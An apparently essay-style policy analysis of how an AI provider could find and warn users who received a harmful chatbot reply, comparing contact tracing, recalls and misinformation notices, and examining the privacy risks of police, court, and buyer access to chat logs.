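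Australia's COVIDSafe app, which used centralised matching, achieved almost nothing in New South Wales. *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2021) covers 619 people who caught the virus locally over six months. Only 137 of them used the app. It suggested 205 contacts, of whom 79 met the definition of a close contact. Manual tracers had already found 62 of those 79, and none of the other 17 became a case. The wrong matches included neighbours in blocks of flats and people waiting in separate cars at drive-through test centres. Checking the matches took up staff time and sometimes delayed warnings to real contacts.

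Canada's app had a modest effect. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that it averted at most 10,894 infections between March and July 2021. Patients had only 24 hours to enter the key that let them alert others, and some may never have received a key.

Vogt and colleagues blame COVIDSafe's failure partly on low uptake and poor accuracy. The app also had fewer contacts left to find, because manual tracers in New South Wales identified about 41 close contacts per case, while those in England reached 1.8. A warning adds little if somebody else would have given it anyway. Most people who get bad advice from a chatbot have nobody else to warn them, so in this respect they are more like people in England.

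### What a warning about an AI reply might achieve

Kendall and colleagues' model multiplies five factors:

cases averted = notifications × share of recipients infected × share of the infectious period before they would have found out anyway × reduction in risky contacts × cases in the onward chain

The last factor made the app much more valuable. In its first three months, about 102,000 of the people it notified tested positive, but by the model's estimate it averted 284,000 cases. That is nearly three averted cases for each infected person it warned, because infections lead to more infections. Bad drug advice can also spread between people, but probably much less.

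A similar calculation for the drug example, leaving out any spread, would be

people protected = warnings × share read × share of readers still going to take both drugs × share of those who heed the warning

Suppose the search produces about 17,000 correct warnings after allowing for missing records and missed matches. If 60% of recipients read the warning, 5% of readers were still going to take both drugs, and half of those change their minds, then

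17,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 255

If the provider takes a week longer and only 1% of readers are still going to take both drugs, the result falls to 51 people. They may be glad of the warning, but the provider has to scan 200 million conversations to reach them.

These inputs are invented, and there is little data to replace them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* classifies the responses in nearly 7,000 media reports of AI incidents, but leaves it to later research to determine whether any response reduced harm.

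### Notices about propaganda and false rumours

Social media companies have tried to warn people about content they had already seen. In 2017, Facebook told the US Senate that posts by a Russian propaganda organisation might have reached 126 million people. It had estimated that 29 million received the posts directly, then roughly quadrupled that number to allow for sharing.

This estimate was useful to Congress, but Facebook couldn't use it to contact anyone. When Senator Jack Reed asked whether Facebook would notify the people affected, its general counsel, Colin Stretch, said he wasn't sure it could identify them, because the numbers came from modelling (Fortune's *Facebook Pressured to Notify People Who Saw Russian Posts* (2017)). Critics doubted this because Facebook tracks likes and clicks for advertising. Just Security's *Members of Congress Ask Facebook to Notify Users Exposed to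 Russian Propaganda* records Facebook's argument that being open with the committee should be enough. Reed replied that telling senators wouldn't immediately inform the people who had thought the posts were genuine.

Facebook then announced a page where users could check whether they had followed any of the Russian accounts. According to The Day's *Did you 'like' Russian propaganda?*, the page wouldn't tell them whether they had only seen the posts. Twitter (2018) sent notices directly, first to 677,775 people and eventually to about 1.4 million. The first group had followed one of the propaganda accounts or had retweeted or liked its posts. Twitter also counted quotes, replies and mentions, according to BuzzFeed News. It acknowledged that its notices wouldn't reach everyone who had seen the posts. Twitter later found that 228 of the accounts it had linked to Russia were more likely Venezuelan,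 so some notices may have been wrong.

An AI provider could do better in one respect, because it has a record of every reply it sent until it deletes the log, whether or not the user reacted. But the record doesn't show whether the user read the reply or believed it.

Facebook tried again during the pandemic. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) announced messages for people who had liked, commented on or reacted to dangerous COVID-19 misinformation that Facebook had since removed. The messages linked to a general list of debunked myths. Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation* reports that the messages were widely criticised as vague. In December 2020, Facebook replaced them with notifications that opened to show the post, how the user had interacted with it and why it was false.

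Since 2023, X, formerly Twitter, has notified people when a post they engaged with later receives a Community Note, a correction written by other users (Social Media Today). It waits until the note has been up for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications* describes a similar test at Meta. The wait makes X less likely to send a correction that is later removed, but a day would be too long for someone about to take two medicines together because of a harmful AI output.

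Experiments suggest that corrections can change beliefs. In research commissioned by the campaign group Avaaz, they reduced belief in false claims by half on average and by 61% at most. Knight Foundation's *Facebook's responsibility* (2020) argues that Facebook should show fact-checks to everyone who saw a false post, but acknowledges that participants in its own study saw the correction immediately, whereas Facebook's users would see it later. In *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, Song, Chae and Groeling (2026) report two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, in which the effect of corrections was often temporary. A temporary effect is less of a problem if the reader throws the pills away tonight than if they tell a sister about the combination in six months.

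### Notices from AI companies

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, contacted the affected subscribers and published an explanation. Because the fault concerned account data, OpenAI did not need to judge what anyone's conversation said.

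A regulator has also ordered an AI company to contact its customers. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" that wrote legal documents and gave advice, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of never testing whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 gave the company 180 days to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 and whose address it had. The company also had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it had identified.

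DoNotPay could choose the recipients by subscription date, without opening any legal documents. As a result, the notice gave customers very little information. The prescribed text says that the FTC considered some of the advertising false and that DoNotPay has stopped making the claims. It doesn't advise customers to have their documents checked, and nobody could learn from it whether their demand letter contained a mistake. The notice would be a weak warning about harmful outputs, but the FTC's case was about advertising.

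### Product recalls and blood transfusions

During the 2017 hearings, Senator Mark Warner compared Facebook to a medical facility that has to tell patients they were exposed to a disease. This is closer to a product recall than to contact tracing, because the facility warns people about something that happened in its own care. An AI provider's situation is also closer to a recall, because the provider supplied the faulty reply and may have a record of who received it, and the recipients are not usually a danger to anyone else.

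A recall can be much less intrusive than a search of conversations. A carmaker looks up the serial numbers of cars with faulty brakes and contacts their registered owners, without needing to know where they drive. An AI provider can do much the same if everyone who used a faulty version is at risk. In the drug example, however, the provider has to examine the text of conversations.

Look-back, the tracing of blood transfusions, is a better model when several organisations hold the records. If a donor tests positive for HIV or hepatitis C, the blood service identifies earlier donations that might have been infectious and tells the hospitals that received them. The hospitals look up which patients received the blood, and in the United States they have 12 weeks to make reasonable attempts to notify those patients. This doesn't require giving the blood service the patients' names or telling the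 patients who the donor was. The provider and the pharmacy could divide the work in the same way, using request numbers instead of donation numbers.

Both models rest on the assumption that somebody has a duty to warn. US law sometimes requires a manufacturer to warn earlier buyers when it discovers a problem with a product. In the 2017 Reuters report carried by Fortune, the law professor Christopher Robinette said this duty probably didn't apply to Facebook, because courts would regard posts as a service and would be reluctant to interfere with free speech. He still thought notifying users was a good idea. An AI company could make the same argument, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

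The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, is more specific. Under Article 35, a company that recalls a product or issues a safety warning must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify, without undue delay. If it already collects customers' personal data, it must use that data to notify them. If it can't reach everyone, it must also publish the warning widely. Under Article 36, a recall notice must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

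The regulation also requires a company that runs a product registration system or loyalty scheme for purposes other than safety to let customers give separate contact details for safety messages only. The company may collect only the details it needs for those messages and may not use them for anything else. It may still use its other customer data for marketing where privacy law allows.

The regulation probably does not cover a general chatbot, which is an online service and not an item somebody buys. Even if it did, a duty to notify consumers whom a company "can identify" does not clearly require the company to search private conversations to identify them. But an AI provider could voluntarily offer the same safety-only address. A user who opened an account with a work email, for example, could give a private one for warnings.

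### Protecting other people and protecting oneself

People who take part in contact tracing give up some privacy to protect others. A patient who uploads keys from a contact-tracing app gets no medical benefit, and a contact who quarantines may be healthy. If someone refuses, others may catch the disease, so governments have sometimes made cooperation compulsory.

A warning about an AI reply mostly protects the person who receives it, so anyone who refuses to have their conversations searched mainly gives up their own protection. That weakens the case for searching them against their will. Refusal also does less harm to other people than it does in contact tracing. A contact-tracing app loses 19% of its coverage if one user in ten leaves. If one user in ten refused to let an AI provider search their chats, the provider would miss only about 10% of the recipients and could still warn the rest.

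A provider can therefore ask for permission, for example when a user opens an account: "If we discover that we gave dangerous advice, may we search your chats to see whether you received it?" The user has to answer without knowing whether they will ever need the warning. In the drug example, no more than one user in 5,000 received the advice, so a user who agrees accepts a small loss of privacy in exchange for protection against an unlikely harm, a little like buying insurance.

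Many people will skip the question, so the default matters. Requiring people to opt in respects their privacy more but would miss users who would have agreed if they had thought about it. Searching by default and letting people opt out seems defensible for advice that could kill someone, provided the search is narrow and users know about it, but it is harder to justify for a bad restaurant recommendation.

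The argument from self-protection has important exceptions. A parent may ask about a baby's dose, a nurse may pass the answer on to patients, and someone who misjudges a sedative may drive a bus. Other people then bear the risk, as they do in an epidemic, and a baby can't opt in. HIV look-back also partly protects patients' sexual partners.

The provider may not be able to tell which users these are without reading their conversations, which would invade the privacy of people who had refused a search. It would be better to base the exception on the product. For instance, a hospital could require searches for its staff's medical assistant, while the same model's consumer app let each user choose. A user's consent also doesn't cover the relatives and friends they write about, so a user who agrees to a search of their own chats could expose a sister's illness without her agreement.

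### When a warning does harm

A warning can reveal a secret to the wrong person. A message about mixing two drugs might appear on a family tablet's lock screen, or reach a work account that the employer can read. The provider could send a neutral message, such as "We have corrected an answer you received", and show the details only after the user signs in. But a message that is too bland is easy to ignore, just as Facebook's first COVID-19 notices were easy to misunderstand. Fraudsters can also easily imitate a neutral message with a link, so asking people to open the app themselves is safer.

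Some warnings frighten people without helping them. A mother who learns that the dose she gave her baby last month was too high needs to know whether a doctor can still check for damage. If there is nothing left to check, the warning may still help her claim compensation. In either case, it should include what to do and whom to call.

A careless warning can also lead to a new injury. A patient who reads that two medicines are dangerous together might stop taking both, and suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug can cause seizures. The warning therefore has to include what to do next, such as calling a pharmacist before taking another dose. A clinician should check the wording, even if that delays the warning by an hour.

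False alarms have already caused harm in contact tracing. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes users who had to isolate for ten days because of incorrect alerts or test results, which hurt their income and well-being. Too many alerts may also drive people away. In June and July 2021 the NHS app sent so many that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September, which Kendall and colleagues think may have been partly a reaction to the alerts and the bad publicity. An unnecessary warning about drugs does less harm than ten days of isolation, but if a provider's search produced as many false flags as correct ones, its users could start to ignore its warnings too.

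The provider may also be wrong about which replies were harmful. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. It took the claim off the list that May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. If it had sent a firm correction in February to everyone who had liked such a post, it would later have had to correct that message. Medical advice changes too, so a notice should give the date and source of the new advice.

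Finally, a warning may have to repeat the harmful output it corrects. As with a published list of descriptions, this is most dangerous when the output is something like a recipe for a poison. Someone who asked for the recipe on purpose doesn't need a warning. People who received it by accident, perhaps while asking about cleaning products, could get a notice that lists only which products to keep apart.

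### Telling one person or telling everyone

The provider can avoid tracing altogether by showing a notice to everyone who opens the app, or it can choose something between that and an individual warning. The table shows the options in the drug example.

| Notice | What the provider looks up | Whom it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| In-app notice to everyone | Nothing | People who don't realise it applies to them, or have stopped using the app |
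| Notice to users of the faulty version | Which accounts were active in the 48 hours | People who don't realise it applies to them |
| In-app notice with a "check my chats" button | The chats of people who press the button | People who ignore it or have deleted the chat |
| Individual notice | Every stored conversation from the 48 hours | People whose chats are gone or whom the search overlooks |

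An individual notice warns more people than a general one only if enough recipients would fail to recognise themselves in the general notice. With the earlier assumptions, about 10,200 people would read an individual warning (60% of 17,000). Suppose that 80% of the 20,000 recipients open the app within a week and see a general notice, and that 40% of those realise it is about them. The general notice would then warn 6,400 people. It would match the individual notice if about 64% of those who saw it recognised themselves, which is plausible if the notice names both drugs and less plausible if the fault is hard to describe.

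The general notice is also faster, because the provider can publish it as soon as an expert has confirmed the mistake, while the search still needs testing and review. But it would interrupt 80 million people, or 12,500 for each recipient who recognised themselves. If the provider did this every week, most people would soon close the notices without reading them. The provider might show the notice more prominently to people who ask about medicines again, which would require checking new questions as they arrive but not searching old ones.

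The button is a compromise, similar to Facebook's page where users could check which Russian accounts they had followed. If 3% of the 80 million pressed it, the provider would search only those 2.4 million people's chats, at their request. If half of the recipients who saw the notice pressed it, the search would find about 6,800 of the 20,000 recipients. The search would also reassure most of the others who were worried, which a general notice can't do. But people have to suspect a problem before they press the button.

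For the drug advice, the provider could publish a general notice with a button on the first day and send individual warnings once it had tested its search. It might skip the individual warnings if the danger were minor or had already passed. A notice in the app would not help the patients in the hospital scenario, whose doctors used an AI assistant that left out follow-up appointments. Those patients never used the assistant and may not know that it exists, so the hospital would have to check its own records and call them.

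## Use of the records by police, courts and buyers

After a provider warns the recipients of a harmful output, it still holds the records it used to find them. Police, opposing lawyers and other companies may want those records for their own purposes. Such secondary use caused problems for several contact-tracing systems during the pandemic, and since 2025 it has extended to stored AI conversations.

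### Police and contact-tracing data

When Singapore launched TraceTogether, the government promised to use its data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a junior minister, told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, because the criminal procedure code let them demand any data they needed. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, a minister who had publicly repeated the promise, said that the police had already done so in a murder case. He admitted that he had not been thinking of the code when he made the promise.

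The police power existed before the app, and the law made no exception for the app's data. In February 2021 parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years.

It is hard to tell how much trust the government lost. About 78% of residents were using TraceTogether when Tan spoke, and the share later passed 90%. But the government had already announced that people would need the app or a matching token to enter many public places, so the rise doesn't show that residents were content with the disclosure. Someone who resented it could also have kept the app and switched off Bluetooth.

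Germany's Luca app recorded visits to restaurants and other venues. Guests scanned a code at the door, and the app encrypted their contact details so that reading them required both the venue's key and the health office's key. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted to find witnesses. The local health office entered an infection that had never happened, the restaurant released its data, and the police got the contact details of 21 guests. Germany's Infection Protection Act already prohibited this. The Mainz prosecutors apologised in January 2022.

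Splitting the keys between the restaurant and the health office protected guests if one of them was dishonest, but not if both wanted, in good faith, to help the police. An AI provider that requires a second person to approve each search of its logs has the same weakness, especially if both people work for the same company.

Some German politicians urged people to delete Luca, and several states let their contracts with the company lapse. The incident probably contributed to the states' decisions, but they also had less reason to pay for the app by then, because the Omicron variant was spreading so fast that many health offices had stopped tracing restaurant guests.

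In May 2020, within a month of launching its COVIDSafe app and before anything had gone wrong, Australia passed the Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. It overrode existing police powers, so police could not get the data with a warrant, and it banned employers and shops from requiring people to use the app. A government watchdog later found that intelligence agencies had picked up some COVIDSafe data while lawfully collecting other data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

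The law covered only COVIDSafe. Western Australia had its own check-in app, SafeWA, and police there obtained its records during a murder investigation. The state had to pass a separate law in June 2021 to stop police access. Despite COVIDSafe's strong legal protection, fewer than a quarter of the patients in the New South Wales study used it.

### Two court orders against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. To show that ChatGPT reproduced them, the newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's replies to ordinary users.

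On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered most consumer chats, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted from their own view. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges thought sampling the chats, removing identifying details and restricting who could read them by court order protected users enough.

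The restriction on readers is probably the most important of these. Wen and Li found that a model can sometimes name the author of a redacted transcript, but the court could punish a lawyer who tried this with the ChatGPT sample. Millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit, and have probably never heard of the court's order, now depend on strangers to obey it.

The dispute has since moved on to how OpenAI handled its logs. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversations and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that in early November the court had still not ruled on the larger question of whether OpenAI's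 use of the articles was lawful.

If a provider builds software to find everyone who received a harmful reply, its opponents in an unrelated lawsuit can ask a judge to order the provider to run it for them. If the provider promptly deletes the results to protect its users, it may have to explain to a judge why it destroyed evidence.

### Reports to the police

A provider can also hand over a conversation without waiting for a demand. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of referring imminent threats to the police. In October 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Kresak, 2026) reported the arrest of a woman whose chatbot conversation an AI company had passed to the police. The conversation allegedly included a threat to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office.

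Companies also face pressure to report more. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer in June 2025 for violent content, but that a second account stayed active. The province and victims' families have filed dozens of lawsuits in California alleging that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's chats sealed, partly because US law restricts what providers may disclose. The judge refused and allowed only narrow redactions.

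The people in these cases seemed dangerous to others, but a search for recipients of bad drug advice is meant to find people who are themselves at risk. The two groups can overlap. If the advice concerned illegal drugs, or a conversation mentioned a stolen prescription, a reviewer trying only to send a warning would also find evidence of a crime. Users who expected a visit from the police would have good reason to refuse permission for the search. A provider could promise that its tracing staff will report only immediate threats to someone's life. It would need to decide this before the search, because an employee who has just read about a crime will find it hard to ignore.

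### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of which pose as friends, lovers or therapists. When two consumer groups tested it, one "therapist" character promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to a court filing by state attorneys general cited in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

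The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and arranged to auction its assets. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), these included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in the names of minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Some of the chats dealt with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or self-harm.

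The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states cited a sentence in the same policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In early November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had proposed. Under the terms the first bidder signed on 16 November, the chats would be transferred without further consent and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

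A coalition of 42 attorneys general filed its objections a week later. It said the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request. The buyer could use the data for anything and resell it without telling the users, the states or the court. The attorneys general also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

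They also objected to the bidder. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding, and nobody outside the company knew who was behind it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved it as lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The court also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog dropped their objections to the bidder's role once the backer was known.

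Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would keep running the service, that users' chats would move with it so they could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts of under-18 users would transfer. The court must still approve the sale, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

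The company has a point, because a new owner can't keep the service going without the chats, and a user who has spent two years talking to a character may be glad to see it continue. Leaving out minors' accounts also meets one of the states' main demands, though it presumably won't protect children who gave a false age. But the buyer can run the service without being free to use the data however it likes, and certainly without the old risk scores.

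### A list of flagged people

Those risk scores resemble what a tracing search would produce. In the drug example, the search would return a list of up to 20,000 conversations, mostly from households where somebody takes one of the two drugs. If the harmful output had encouraged self-harm, the list would identify people who had been in despair.

An insurer, an employer or a blackmailer would find the list of recipients much more useful than the raw log, because the provider has already searched the log and had people check the result. The list is also easier to steal or attach to an email, since 20,000 addresses fit in a file smaller than a photograph. Tracing therefore creates a new privacy risk even if the provider already held all the conversations.

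A later reader may also misread a flag that means "our model gave this person bad advice" as "this person has a problem with drugs". A provider can reduce this risk by storing a neutral case number instead of a description, and by keeping the list out of users' ordinary account records, where a buyer would find it.

### Asking who matches

Police usually ask a company for the records of someone they already suspect. In a reverse search, they give the company a place, a time or a phrase and ask for data on everyone who matches. NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, describes a reverse warrant as one "where police search first and identify a suspect later".

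The best-known reverse searches are geofence warrants, which police use to find out whose phones were in a certain area, and keyword warrants, which they use to find out who typed certain words into a search engine. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, considers both inherently overbroad because they cover everyone who was in the area or searched for the words. The law professor Paul Ohm expects the method to spread to chatbots because of the "gold mine of evidence" they hold, according to Stanford CIS (2026). He thinks reverse searches are probably illegal under existing US law.

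A provider's search for a harmful output has this form. Suppose someone dies from the two drugs in the example, and the police suspect murder. They could ask the provider for everyone who mentioned both drugs during those 48 hours. The provider's filter found 400,000 such conversations, so the police would receive the private medical questions of several hundred thousand people to look for one killer. If the provider had already built and tested the filter to send warnings, it could hardly argue that the request was technically difficult.

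Reverse searches can also become routine quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records, which became public in Maine in autumn 2025, was narrower. It came from an investigation of a dark-web site, according to Best Lawyers. The suspect had told an undercover agent what he had recently asked ChatGPT, and the government wanted to know whose account the prompts came from. The prompts were so unusual that they would probably match only one person, whereas a question about two common medicines would match many users.

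### What the Supreme Court decided about location data

The geofence figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

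Google first supplied data without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a single hour. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the area. The officers then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. The government argued that no search had taken place, because two hours of data reveal little and Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google. The second argument relies on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a business, such as their bank.

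Six of the nine justices rejected both arguments. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, pointed out that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the police could choose those hours afterwards from a complete record. She also doubted that users had shared their location in any ordinary sense, because Google had repeatedly prompted them to switch the service on without explaining how closely it would track them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone passes information to some company, and Kagan didn't think they should lose their rights by using one.

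The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled it invalid because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. A different appeals court had held in 2024 that no geofence warrant can be valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant.

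### Does the ruling protect chats?

Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat about one's health seems to belong in the same category. The digital rights group EFF expects the decision to have broad implications for data from other apps, and according to NC Criminal Law, it might apply to warrants for search terms.

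Kagan wrote that users had not shared their location in the sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it", but someone who types a question into a chatbot does want the company's system to use it. A court could therefore treat the company as the recipient of the message, as a bank is the recipient of a deposit slip. The user could reply that they want an answer from a machine and don't want anyone at the company to read the question. That seems the better description of how people use chatbots, but no Supreme Court decision has adopted it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Court has never fully explained why location data differ from bank records, which leaves lower courts with little to apply to a new kind of record.

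Before the ruling, the law firm Perkins Coie said it was an open question whether chatbot conversations were protected. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers can disclose, may also protect users. Stanford CIS argues that this law already requires a warrant for prompts and replies, whatever the Constitution requires.

Even if courts extend *Chatrie* to chats, the protection will have large gaps. Police could still obtain chats with a judge's approval, and the Court didn't decide whether a judge may approve a reverse search of a chat log. In an emergency, police may not need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it would not have kept the 20 million chats from The New York Times or Character.AI's data from an investment firm. Just Security points out that the ruling also doesn't settle whether the government may buy data that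 it would otherwise need a warrant to demand.

Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History on users' own phones, which has solved much of the problem. It told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The police can still search an individual phone once they have a suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave officers his passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. Storing reply identifiers on users' devices would protect the recipients of a harmful output in the same way, as long as the text on the provider's server didn't identify them.

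### What a law can add to a promise

The pandemic laws gave tracing data four kinds of protection that AI logs in the United States mostly lack.

| Protection | COVIDSafe, Australia | TraceTogether, Singapore, from February 2021 | Ordinary AI logs, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on police use | No access, even with a warrant | Seven categories of serious crime | Police need legal process; whether the Constitution demands a warrant is unsettled |
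| Prison for misuse | Up to five years | Up to two years | No specific offence for a provider that reuses its own logs |
| Use as evidence | Only in cases about misuse of the data | In cases about those crimes | Generally allowed |
| Shutdown | Deletion of all data when the minister ends the scheme | Deletion when the minister ends the scheme | None |

A company can copy the limits in the first row into its privacy policy, but a judge can override the policy and a bankruptcy can end it. Only legislation binds the people who might demand the records. Even a legal limit on use works only if officials know about it and expect consequences for breaking it. The Mainz police and health office broke a clear rule, and the public learned of the breach from journalists.

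Criminal penalties put the risk on the individual who runs the search. They probably matter most inside an organisation, where a clerk who could go to prison for complying with a police officer's request has a good excuse to refuse. They do little against a foreign buyer or a thief.

A ban on using the records as evidence removes much of the reason to ask for them. Australia's ban was simple because nobody needed COVIDSafe data to win compensation. An AI provider's records, however, may be the only proof that a chatbot told somebody to take a dangerous combination of drugs, so a complete ban would protect the company from claims by people it had injured. A fairer rule would bar anyone from using the records against the user they concern but let that user or their family rely on them in court. Some cases would still be hard, such as that of a nurse who passed the bad advice to a patient and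 is now a defendant.

The rule would also have to cover the warning. If the police can't use the provider's list but can seize a phone showing the message "We have corrected an answer you received about these two drugs", they learn much the same thing about its owner.

### Ending an investigation when the service continues

Australia switched off COVIDSafe in August 2022, and its law then required the data to be deleted. This was possible because the app had only one purpose, which had ended. An AI service has no comparable end point. Its provider wants to run it for decades, uses the logs for billing and improvement as well as safety, and will keep finding new faults. If the provider promised to delete everything "when the emergency is over", deletion could be postponed indefinitely, because somebody could always point to a new emergency.

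An individual investigation does end, however, so the provider could attach the shutdown to that. No provider appears to have published such a rule. For the drug example, it might work like this:

1. Before the search, the provider writes down the fault, the 48 hours it will search, the exact question and a closing date, such as 60 days after it sends the last warning.
2. It keeps everything the search produces in a separate store with its own encryption key. This includes the filter's 400,000 conversations, the classifier's 19,000 or so flags and the final list of recipients.
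3. It deletes the false matches as soon as reviewers have rejected them, without waiting for the closing date.
4. It offers each recipient a signed copy of the harmful reply, which they can keep as proof.
5. On the closing date it destroys the key, so that nobody can read what is left, and publishes only totals, such as how many conversations it searched and how many people it warned.

If the provider had paused its normal deletion of chats during the investigation, the original deletion dates would apply again from the closing date. Anyone wanting to extend the investigation would have to convince someone outside the company, because employees will usually find a reason to keep useful data longer.

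The fourth step gives a copy of the evidence to the user, who has the best reason to have it. An injured user could then claim compensation years later, even if the provider no longer had a list. A jealous partner might find the copy, so the provider should let people decline it.

Lawsuits are the main threat to this arrangement. A provider that expects victims to sue over the bad advice generally has a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can order it to keep records it had promised to destroy, as Wang did with OpenAI. The provider could ask the judge to limit such an order to the people who are suing, or to let an independent custodian hold the key, but the judge may refuse. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the provider's notice to users should therefore describe the closing date as a plan that a court may postpone.
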